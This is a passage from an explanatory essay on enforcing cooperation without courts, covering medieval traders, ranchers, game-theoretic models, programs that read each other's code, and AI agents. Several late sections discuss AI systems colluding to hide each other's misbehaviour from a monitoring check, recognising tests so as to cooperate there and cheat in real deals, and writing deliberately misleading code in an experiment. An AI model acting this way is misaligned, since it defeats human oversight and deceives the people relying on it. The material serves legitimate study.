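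Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Geniza can't show how much the traders used courts, because Muslim courts kept their records in Arabic script and the rule about depositing papers applied to Hebrew script. Greif answers that many documents in Arabic script survive there. He adds that Nahray ben Nissīm, the most prominent Maghribi trader of his time, appears in both Jewish and Muslim courts over matters such as estates, but not over disputes with agents.

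Counts of lawsuits are weaker evidence than they seem. As Greif himself notes, there would be few lawsuits if a court were so effective that nobody dared to cheat, or if it were too weak to be worth using.

Individual disputes are better evidence. In 1085, a trader named Yahūda took steps to sue a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money since they went into business about ten years earlier. The two had never drawn up a legal contract, and Yahūda acted only after hearing that the man was in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant who relied on the courts probably would not have done business that way.

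Courts were still useful to the Maghribis. Greif accepts that courts registered agreements, publicised misconduct and helped to define it. When Khallūf and his pepper client disputed their accounts about twelve years after the sale, respected elders worked through the figures and proposed a settlement. The letters best support the view that judges and elders helped to establish what had happened, while other traders did much of the punishing. They are good evidence that reputation can discipline people hundreds of miles apart, but not that it would have worked as well without courts.

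### The ranchers of Shasta County

Ranchers in Shasta County, in northern California, had access to modern courts but mostly ignored them when cattle strayed. The law professor Robert Ellickson went there to test an idea that the economist Ronald Coase had illustrated with straying cattle. The idea is that if a rancher and a farmer can bargain at no cost, a worthwhile fence will get built whichever of them the law favours. Suppose a $50 fence would prevent $100 of damage to the farmer's crops. The rancher builds it if the law makes him pay for the damage, and otherwise the farmer pays for it.

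The county suited the test because its law on stray cattle varied from place to place. On "open range", a rancher usually owed nothing when his cattle wandered onto unfenced land, but on "closed range" he had to pay for the damage even if he had been careful. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that this difference hardly affected how neighbours settled disputes. Under either rule, they generally believed that an owner should control his cattle and make good any damage they did.

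Many of them didn't know the law well anyway. A careless rancher could be liable to a driver who hit a cow on open range, but *Order without Law*, Ellickson's 1991 book on the county, describes a common belief that the driver always has to pay for the cow.

Custom required people to put up with a little damage from a stray animal, tell its owner and perhaps look after it until he fetched it. Neighbours kept a rough mental tally of favours and injuries, so a rancher whose cattle had eaten someone's grass might repay him by helping to mend a fence. If the tally stayed lopsided, the victim complained and then gossiped, but seldom sued. If the neighbour still did nothing, the victim might threaten to harm the cattle, and some people carried out the threat even though the law generally forbade it.

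Ellickson concluded that the law made little difference because using it was too much trouble. Learning the rules, hiring a lawyer and souring relations with someone who would live next door for years could all be worse than losing some grass. Coase had also predicted that the legal rule wouldn't matter, but for the opposite reason. He expected neighbours to bargain around it easily, whereas Ellickson's ranchers never started from their legal rights.

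The evidence in Ellickson's book is too narrow to show that law is unnecessary for order, which is how Caplan's (1992) review sums up the book's argument. These disputes were mostly over small losses between people who expected to be neighbours for years, and Ellickson found them readier to turn to law when the stakes were high or the other party was a stranger. Legal titles, rather than gossip, determined who owned each piece of land.

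*Beastly Neighbors*, another review, points out that Ellickson himself sometimes describes the law as shaping informal norms. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objects more generally that Coase and Ellickson both rely on a flawed view of people as rational calculators.

### Repetition can also preserve bad arrangements

The traders and ranchers don't show that people who deal repeatedly will arrive at good rules. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for the general result that players who care enough about future dealings can sustain any feasible pattern of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the parcel exchange, this minimum is 1, because someone who always sends empty boxes gets at least 1 each time.

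Honest trade at 2 each is therefore an equilibrium when *d* is high enough. So is an arrangement in which the café owner cheats in every third exchange and the carpenter always stays honest. He averages 2.33 and she averages 1.33. If she ever sends an empty box, he stops sending honest parcels for good, which leaves her with 1 per exchange from then on. With *d* at 0.9, she does better by staying honest. Mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, whatever *d* is.

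The theorem gives no reason to expect the good outcome rather than the others. The same kind of boycott that deters embezzlers can just as well enforce a rule against trading with a despised minority.

### A judge with no power to punish

Gossip is also impractical in a large community, where traders can't all keep track of one another's conduct. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a private judge who solves this problem by keeping records. He hears complaints, awards damages and notes who hasn't paid, but he can't force anyone to pay. Before a deal, each trader can pay him a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Only traders who have paid the fee can bring a complaint if the deal goes wrong.

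The parcel exchange shows why traders might obey such a judge. Suppose *d* is 0.8, the fee is 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5 to bring, and the judge orders a cheat to pay his victim 2. A trader with a clean record earns 1.9 per exchange after the fee. A trader with an unpaid judgment earns 1, or 0.9 less, because nobody will deal honestly with him. Over the four later exchanges he can expect, a clean record is worth 4 × 0.9, or 3.6, which is more than the 2 he was ordered to pay.

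A cheat who owes 2 will therefore pay it. Since he gained only 1 by cheating, he ends up worse off than if he had been honest. His victim will complain, because the award is larger than the cost of bringing the case. Traders also have a reason to pay the fee, because they can't complain without paying it, and a partner who knows they can't complain will cheat them.

Each trader has to ask the judge only one question, so the system can work even among people who never meet twice. But it relies on an honest judge, because a corrupt one could demand bribes by threatening to falsely report that a trader has an unpaid judgment.

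Milgrom and colleagues' model shows how records could take the place of force, but their historical example, the Champagne fairs, is poor evidence that records did so. These were a series of large trading fairs in medieval France. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), they had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes doubts about whether the medieval "law merchant" ever existed as a legal code. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) conclude more broadly that economic history doesn't support the idea that private institutions successfully replaced public ones.

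### A shared standard of wrongdoing

Milgrom and colleagues assume that everyone recognises cheating when it happens. Hadfield and Weingast drop this assumption in their model of legal order without a central enforcer, in which a seller serves two buyers. Suppose he earns 2 from each buyer per round and could save 3 by sending one of them worse goods. If only the victim boycotts him in the next round, he loses 2 and still comes out ahead, but if both buyers do, he loses 4 and ends up worse off.

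Each buyer has her own idea of what counts as worse goods, and neither the other buyer nor the seller can work out what it is. A public classification of wrongdoing that all three share lets them predict which conduct will lead to a boycott.

Each buyer still has to be willing to give up a round of purchases over a wrong done to someone else. In the model, she does so because not joining the boycott would signal that the standard no longer suits her. The others would then stop expecting boycotts, and the seller could cheat her as well. Joining is worthwhile for her only if the standard usually matches her own view of what is wrong. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law is typically general, stable and public, since otherwise she couldn't judge whether it would protect her in future.

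The standard has to protect only the buyers whose help is needed for the boycott to work. If two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules don't have to cover wrongs against a peasant who also buys from him. Buyers also have less reason to join as a market grows. With two buyers, the boycott fails if one stays out, but with five hundred, one buyer's absence makes almost no difference and the others learn very little from it.

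### Conditions for order without courts

A group can do without courts only if a cheat can't easily escape a boycott by moving away or changing his name. Ranchers couldn't move away without leaving their land behind. Maghribi traders could recognise one another by their names, birthplaces and relatives. A son also had to answer for his late father's debts, as Yaḥyā did.

The group also has to share information. About 15% of the content of the Geniza merchants' letters is about how other traders behaved, more than any other subject except the transactions themselves. By contrast, research that Greif cites found that none of the thousands of letters in one archive of sixteenth-century Genoese merchants shared the details of a deal with anyone outside it.

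Members need a long enough future in the group to make honesty worthwhile. One Maghribi trader sent his brother and son to Egypt with a large stock of goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran off leaving a large debt, and the authorities seized the goods. The brother got them back by bribery, and the trader had to ask a court to help him recover them. Greif suggests that the brother saw his future in alchemy rather than trade, so a bad reputation among merchants would have done him little harm.

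People must also agree on what counts as a breach and whether one has occurred, or the accused will find defenders. An accuser's reputation can help people decide whether a breach occurred. When Yaḥyā was in trouble, the leader of the North African Jews reassured him that people remembered his accuser's earlier false claims.

Finally, enough members must be willing to accept the losses and risks of punishing others. A rancher loses almost nothing by gossiping, and a merchant who avoids a known cheat may simply be protecting himself. Turning down good business on a stranger's behalf is harder, and harming a neighbour's cattle in retaliation can start a feud. Courts reduce this problem by paying officials to punish people.

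## Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can show a partner the code that determines what it will do next, which is better evidence than a merchant's reputation for how he treated people in the past. If two programs could read each other's code before acting, they might cooperate even as strangers dealing only once, without courts, gossip or the prospect of future business.

Game theorists use open-source games to study programs that read each other's code. In the exchange of parcels, the carpenter and the café owner would each write a program to decide whether to fill the box, and each program would receive the full text of the other before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person would gain by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. In *Program equilibrium* (2011),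 van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it further in 2004.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character and defects otherwise.

If the carpenter and the café owner both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each owner gets 2. If the café owner switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the carpenter's program defects. The café owner then gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so he does better to stay with CliqueBot. The same is true for the carpenter. It was hard for the owners to promise to cooperate if and only if the other did when neither could see into the other's parcel, but now they can make that promise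 in a few lines of code.

The arrangement breaks very easily. Programmers leave comments in code for human readers, and these have no effect on what the program does. Yet *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. The same happens if the café owner writes the identical rule in another programming language. The parties therefore need a convention that settles the exact text beforehand, and strangers who have never been in touch are unlikely to choose the same one.

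Tennenholtz also assumed that the programs run on a shared computer, so the program each player shows is the one that acts. If the café owner used his own computer, he could show CliqueBot to the carpenter but run a program that always defects, and earn 3.

She could still deal with him if she had a reasonably good way to detect the switch. Suppose a check exposes it with probability *p*, and her program defects when that happens. If he cheats, his expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. This is less than the 2 he would get by being honest when *p* is above 0.5. But if cheating a cooperator brought 11 instead of 3, the check would have to catch more than nine in ten switches.

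### Cooperating on proof

CliqueBot is fragile because it checks how the other program is written rather than how it will behave. Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot uses the other program's code and the rules of arithmetic to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

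Proving that a program cooperates takes only a few lines if the program ignores its input and always cooperates. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never receives a payoff of 0.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version that stops searching after checking every possible proof of up to *k* characters. They called it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

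Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is hard to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A proof would seem to require an endless series of proofs about proofs, so both searches would run out and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% of them wrongly concluded that the programs would defect.

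The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. So the system can prove the "if" claim only for statements it can also prove outright, even though the claim sounds like something one could assert of any statement.

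The code of the two DupocBots makes it easy to show that if the statement "both programs cooperate" has a short enough proof, then it is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

Löb's argument uses a sentence, *S*, that refers to itself: "If *S* has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

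1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The proof system can then also prove that *S* has a proof, and combining this with *S* gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate, because of how they are written.
3. So if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what *S* claims, so steps 1 and 2 have just proved *S*.
4. Since *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate.

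Only step 2 depends on how the programs are written. It fails for two programs that always defect, because they would defect even given a proof that they cooperate. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect cooperation from them.

The same reasoning can produce mutual defection. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, or CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots can end up defecting against each other, even though their default seems more cooperative than DupocBot's. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and for large *k* they find it. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could have the same problem. Two organisations that cooperate only because they can't see into each other might turn hostile once they can. They would do better to adopt a policy of cooperating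 based on evidence before becoming more transparent.

### What a limit on proof length changes

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and the limit can change what it does. A CupodBot that considers only proofs of up to 10 characters will cooperate with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

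Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so it doesn't directly cover programs that stop searching at a set limit. Critch later published a version that does, and it guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate for every *k* above some threshold. This is possible partly because a short text can describe a very long search. For example, a limit of a billion takes only ten digits to write.

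A program may not find a proof in time, even if one exists. Critch and colleagues' programs search for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. An alphabet of 30 characters gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of length 20, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If the designers put the proof of mutual cooperation at the top of the list, both programs will find it in a fraction of a second. That works well when the designers know roughly what the other program will look like, but the search will take longer the more that program may differ from what they expected.

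Critch and colleagues couldn't establish what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, though they guessed that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. At the standard payoffs, DupocBot's owner would get 3 and CupodBot's owner would get 0. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the guess right, at least for a proof system they specified themselves, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

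Duclaux and colleagues' argument relies on a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. They set up the proof system so that the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. So DupocBot's search for a proof that its opponent cooperates and CupodBot's search for a proof that its opponent defects must either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates when the opponent defects, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

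Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. AI models wrote most of the work's approximately 159,000 lines. Such checking is useful because even experts in this field make mistakes. Critch and colleagues had set an exercise, marked easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that it defects. Since that opponent never defects, proving the quoted sentence amounts to proving that the program itself won't cooperate. Finding this proof makes the program defect, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

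Some matchups remain unsettled because it can be hard to prove that a search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everything except CupodBot. The program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none, so it cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the program will, which requires proving that the program's search through all proofs of up to *k* characters will find nothing. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within *k* characters. An agent that cooperates only because it found no reason to defect may therefore be harder to trust than one that cooperates for a reason its partner can check.

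### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so with a small probability *e* Oesterheld's program skips the simulation and cooperates.

Suppose both players submit this program with *e* = 0.1. The carpenter's program has a 10% chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise, it simulates the café owner's program, which follows the same rule and may simulate hers, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2 each. The chain has nine simulations on average and exceeds 50 only about once in 200 times.

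Suppose the café owner submits a program that always defects. The carpenter's program cooperates with it 10% of the time and copies its defection the other 90%, so he earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. He would have earned 2 by cooperating. In general, always defecting earns him 1 + 2*e*, which is less than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.5. He would also earn less by cooperating only some of the time. When his program fills its box, he gives up 1 but raises the chance that her program fills its own by 1 − *e*, which is worth 2(1 − *e*) to him. With *e* at 0.1, that is 1.8, which is more than the 1 he gives up.

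Oesterheld's program resembles tit for tat, a policy for repeated dealings that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The program uses a simulation in place of the previous exchange. The chance of running a simulation has to be above 0.5, much as the chance of another exchange had to be at least 0.5 in repeated trade.

With this approach, the carpenter earns 0.9 on average against the constant defector, instead of the 1 she would get by always defecting. She can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller *e*, but then the simulations take longer. At *e* = 0.01, the chain averages 99 simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, also lists long running times among the method's problems.

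A third player makes this much worse. If each program simulates both of the others, then at *e* = 0.1 each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, and the process may never end. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the simulation method to deal with this. It also covers deals in which cooperation depends on private information, such as whether the carpenter's tables wobble. Reading her program wouldn't reveal that, but the players can submit programs that disclose what they know only if the other side's program does something in return.

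Players can cooperate even if they choose different methods. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that a fair program based on simulation and one based on proof cooperate with each other. This removes much of CliqueBot's problem, because the carpenter and the café owner no longer need to agree on the exact text of their programs.

DupocBot and Oesterheld's program also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they could safely cheat it and earn 3. This lets unconditional cooperators survive in a population, where cheats can easily exploit them. Critch and colleagues discuss an alternative called PrudentBot, which makes a further check and defects against anything that cooperates unconditionally. They suggest that such programs could drive out unconditional cooperators, leaving cheats with fewer programs to exploit.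 PrudentBot's original version assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, and Critch and colleagues left open whether a version with a limit could exist.

### Many equilibria remain

Reading each other's code makes mutual cooperation possible but doesn't make it the only stable outcome. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. If only the café owner switches to another program, such as FairBot, the carpenter's program still defects, so the café owner gets at most 1.

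Unfair deals can also be stable. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem that applies to a single exchange. Suppose the carpenter's program always cooperates, the café owner's cooperates with probability 2/3, and each defects if the other's text differs from the agreed one. The café owner gets 2.33 on average and the carpenter gets 1.33, the same split as when he cheated in every third exchange. She has no reason to change her program, because his would then defect and she would get at most 1.

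The parties may also fail to agree. The carpenter could submit a program that accepts only the deal worth 2.33 to her, while the café owner submits one that accepts only the deal worth 2.33 to him. Both programs then defect, and each owner gets 1. Neither owner can change course once the programs are running. Code that others can read makes promises reliable, but the parties still need a way to choose which deal to accept.

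Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, and worked out the result of every pairing. A program received 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The equilibria fell into three groups: those where everyone cooperates, those where everyone defects, and a single equilibrium with a mixture of programs, in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

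They then applied replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Starting from randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

These results are encouraging, because the theory alone gives no reason to expect the good equilibrium. But Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs, and nobody knows what mixture of programs real AI agents would use. Successful programs also have time to spread in the model, so the results don't apply to two agents that have to get a single important deal right the first time.

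### Neural networks and language models

The programs discussed so far are short, and other programs can analyse them. Companies' AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge sets of numbers called weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these weights as incomprehensible to other agents. Proving what a large network will do may be difficult or impossible, so Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prefer simulation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025).

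Even ordinary code can be hard to predict by reading it. No general method can determine how every possible program will behave, and in practice programs struggle even with code whose behavior could be determined. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read one another's code, in which the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

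Lin and colleagues get around the problem by having the agents act through readable code and using a language model to interpret it. The language model reads the other agent's code, writes a program in response and improves it after seeing how it performs. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents have to gather food together. But the agents in these games have much the same goals, so the results don't show that a language model could detect a program written to cheat it.

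Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested both skills. They began with 239 strategies that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A language model read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all of 10 rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every meaningful name with gibberish, so it wasn't just recognising familiar names. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance.

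These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. A reader that caught cheats 84% of the time would be well above the 50% needed at the standard payoffs. But the people who wrote the 239 strategies weren't trying to fool a reader. The test also covered only how a strategy treats a partner that always cooperates, whereas a careful partner would check how it would be treated itself.

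Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one language model, Kimi K2, write programs that played games against each other. They told some copies only to earn as much as possible, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and allowed a third group to deceive, including by writing misleading code. Each pair played 10 matches, and before each new match a copy could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes one.

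The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others, and only they used feints regularly. Still, they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents had moderate losses against deceptive and purely selfish partners, partly because they wrote programs that defended against exploitation.

The researchers fed the average earnings into a replicator model to see which type would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish type always won. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the prisoner's dilemma favours cooperation because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, while a good Coin Game program must also handle positions and timing.

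The experiment supports program equilibrium less than its design might suggest. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler as agents stopped analysing code and instead responded to what the opponent had done. This is direct reciprocity, which also works between ranchers and merchants, who can't read each other's minds. Two agents that met only once would have no past behaviour to respond to, so they would have to rely on the code.

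### Strategies written in plain language

In Glass's game, each player writes a short document in ordinary English, instead of code, explaining how it would treat others. A "dictator" then has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43, roughly five times as much.

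Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and two other models tested as judges agreed with it in 97.5% and 96.3% of cases.

The second-placed strategy, Cooperation coalition, takes from people who share with everybody, cheats included, because they help cheats survive. The third, Chivalry, protects these unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who would exploit them, so the two strategies punish each other. Glass simulated populations from 2,000 random starting mixtures, with strong selection for high earners. In about 80% of them, the coalition's norm became established and the sharers almost disappeared. In the other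 20%, the sharers survived alongside Chivalry. Both outcomes sustain cooperation without any authority.

Everyone taking is still an equilibrium in this game, but Glass argues that sensible players would avoid it, because the coalition's strategy never earns less than always taking and sometimes earns more. The argument assumes that players think there is some chance of meeting each of the other strategies.

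When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes. Glass acknowledges that the language model judging the game settles which one occurs, and that it happens to choose sharing. The judge also carries out every strategy as written, so a player can't promise to share and then take the money. This makes promises reliable, as the shared computer does in Tennenholtz's game. Agents that dealt with each other directly would need another way to make promises reliable.

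### Partial transparency

Real agents will probably know some things about each other but not everything. They may be able to ask each other questions, or know that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities in place of the other's code. A program might learn that its opponent is DupocBot with probability 0.7 and a constant defector with probability 0.3. Each program also has a level of caution, which is how sure it must be that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. In this example, DupocBot would cooperate if its caution were 0.6 and defect if it were 0.8.

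They measure transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for complete knowledge. They also tried two kinds of information, one based on how similarly programs behave and the other on how similar their code is. For each level of caution, they found a threshold below which no simulated population became fully cooperative and above which all of them did:

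| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.8, the threshold for information about behaviour was 0.48, and with information just below it, at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. So moderately trusting programs can cooperate with rather little information, but programs that require certainty need complete transparency.

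The low thresholds depend on the assumption that every program comes from a list of eight that everyone knows, so a clue about which one an opponent is also reveals how it will act. Real agents wouldn't satisfy this assumption, since a stranger's program may not be on any list. The results also rest on a guess by Duclaux and colleagues about a few matchups that the mathematics doesn't settle. Under the opposite guess, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but not through a single clean threshold.

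Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another's work, and the check fails if the two agree to keep quiet about each other's misbehaviour. This collusion is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The transparency that would let AI agents trade without courts could also help them deceive their human supervisors, so a developer who wanted to prevent collusion would have reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

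Similarity-based cooperation needs even less information. In 2023, Oesterheld and several co-authors proposed that each program might see only a single number measuring how similar its opponent is to itself. Both players could then submit programs that cooperate if the number is high enough. If one player switched to a cheating program, the number would fall and the other player's program would defect. At the standard payoffs, this works if the measure detects the switch more than half the time and never gives a false alarm. If it wrongly indicates a difference between two honest programs in one case out of five, honest players average 1.8, and the measure has to detect more than 60% of cheats.

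The measure must also cover anything that could make the agents behave differently. Two copies of a language model have identical weights, but one's owner may have instructed it to take the money without doing its part. Comparing only the weights would miss this difference.

### Checking what another AI runs and what it wants

Duclaux and colleagues proved a limit on all these arrangements. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes in which players choose a single program are those of the ordinary game without code reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves mutual defection. Information about a partner, however much there is, can therefore support cooperation only if it would change if the partner decided to cheat.

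Several technical measures could make switching programs harder. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. The carpenter can use it to confirm that she received the file she expected, but not to check what is running on the café owner's computer, since he can send her the expected file's fingerprint and run something else. Special chips can report which program they have loaded and sign the report so that others can't forge it. The carpenter then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that the café owner hasn't tampered with the chip. The carpenter and the café owner could also run both programs on a neutral party's computer. Neither the chip nor the neutral computer requires a judge, but both depend on a third party.

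Someone who has confirmed which neural network is running must still predict what it will do. The carpenter could test the café owner's AI on a thousand practice deals, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests deter cheating only if the AI can't distinguish them from real deals. If it can, it could cooperate in every test and defect when real goods are at stake. Developers already worry that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested. Simulation has the same weakness, because a network that could detect that another program was simulating it could behave well in the simulation and cheat outside it.

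Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations do, might help. Duclaux and colleagues expect its methods to reveal features that other agents could use to predict a network's behaviour, though they present this as future work. An AI that could reliably read another's goals would learn more than it could from a proof about one exchange, because goals also influence what an agent does in situations its contract doesn't cover. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that AIs might inspect each other's minds for plans to steal requires this kind of ability.

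Program equilibrium doesn't require either side to know the other's goals. CliqueBot, DupocBot and Oesterheld's program choose their moves based only on what the other side's program will do in one particular exchange. Two AIs that couldn't read each other's goals might therefore still be able to cooperate if each wrote a small, readable program and let it make the decision. This would work only if neither AI could take the decision back.

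## AIs that merge their goals or build a joint successor

Even after two programs have read each other's code, each has to trust what the other will do next. Two AIs could avoid this by becoming one agent. They would combine their goals, build a new system to pursue the combination, hand it everything they owned and shut down. Because both original systems would be gone, the arrangement would not depend on either of them keeping a promise afterwards.

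### Why a good deal can fail

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a data centre that is worth 10 to whichever gets it. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.9, and the fight costs each of them 1. A can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8, from fighting, and B can expect 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0. If they divide the data centre, they share the full 10, so any split that gives A between 8 and 10 leaves both better off than fighting.

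Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a range exists under very broad conditions. If A would win with probability *p*, and the two sides would lose shares *a* and *b* of the prize by fighting, both prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. In the example, that range is 0.8 to 1. Since war always involves some loss, Fearon asked what stops rational states from settling inside the range, and identified three obstacles.

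One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose B wrongly believes that it has an even chance of winning. It then expects 4 from a fight and won't settle for less. A won't settle for less than 8, so they can't agree on how to divide the 10 available. A can announce how strong it is, but a weak A would make the same announcement. A may also lose too much by proving its strength. If its advantage is a flaw in B's security, B will repair the flaw as soon as A demonstrates it. Fearon cites a historian who suggests that the Japanese army's secrecy may have led Russians to underrate it before the two countries went to war in 1904.

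Another obstacle is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A and B agree to draw lots for the data centre, with a 90% chance for A. The draw is worth 9 to A and 1 to B on average, which is better for both than fighting. But as with the two countries and the ten-sided die, A will attack if it loses the draw, because fighting is worth 8 to it and accepting the result is worth nothing. That raises A's total chance of getting the data centre to 99%. A now expects 9.8 and B expects 0, so B gains nothing from the deal. If each side lost only 0.5 of value by fighting, B would expect 0.5 from fighting at once and 0.05 from the draw, so it would fight.

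Finally, the prize may be indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Fearon found this obstacle the least convincing, since rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Drawing lots with the same odds as a war is always better than fighting, because it avoids the destruction, but the loser may not accept the result.

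Dividing the data centre can be safer than a draw. If A takes 9 and leaves B with 1, A has no reason to attack for the rest, because it would gain 0.9 × 1 − 1, or −0.1. But if owning most of the data centre makes A strong enough to win while losing only 0.5 in the fight, A would gain 0.4 by attacking.

Powell traces several kinds of war to shifts in power. In a model with two very patient states, the declining state attacks immediately if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to trigger an attack. An AI that expected its rival to receive a large shipment of chips next month could be in the same position as the declining state.

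### One agent in place of two

In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that AIs could get around such problems by merging. In Dai's comparison, two AIs that want to cooperate are like two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds the cost of getting managers and staff to serve the owners.

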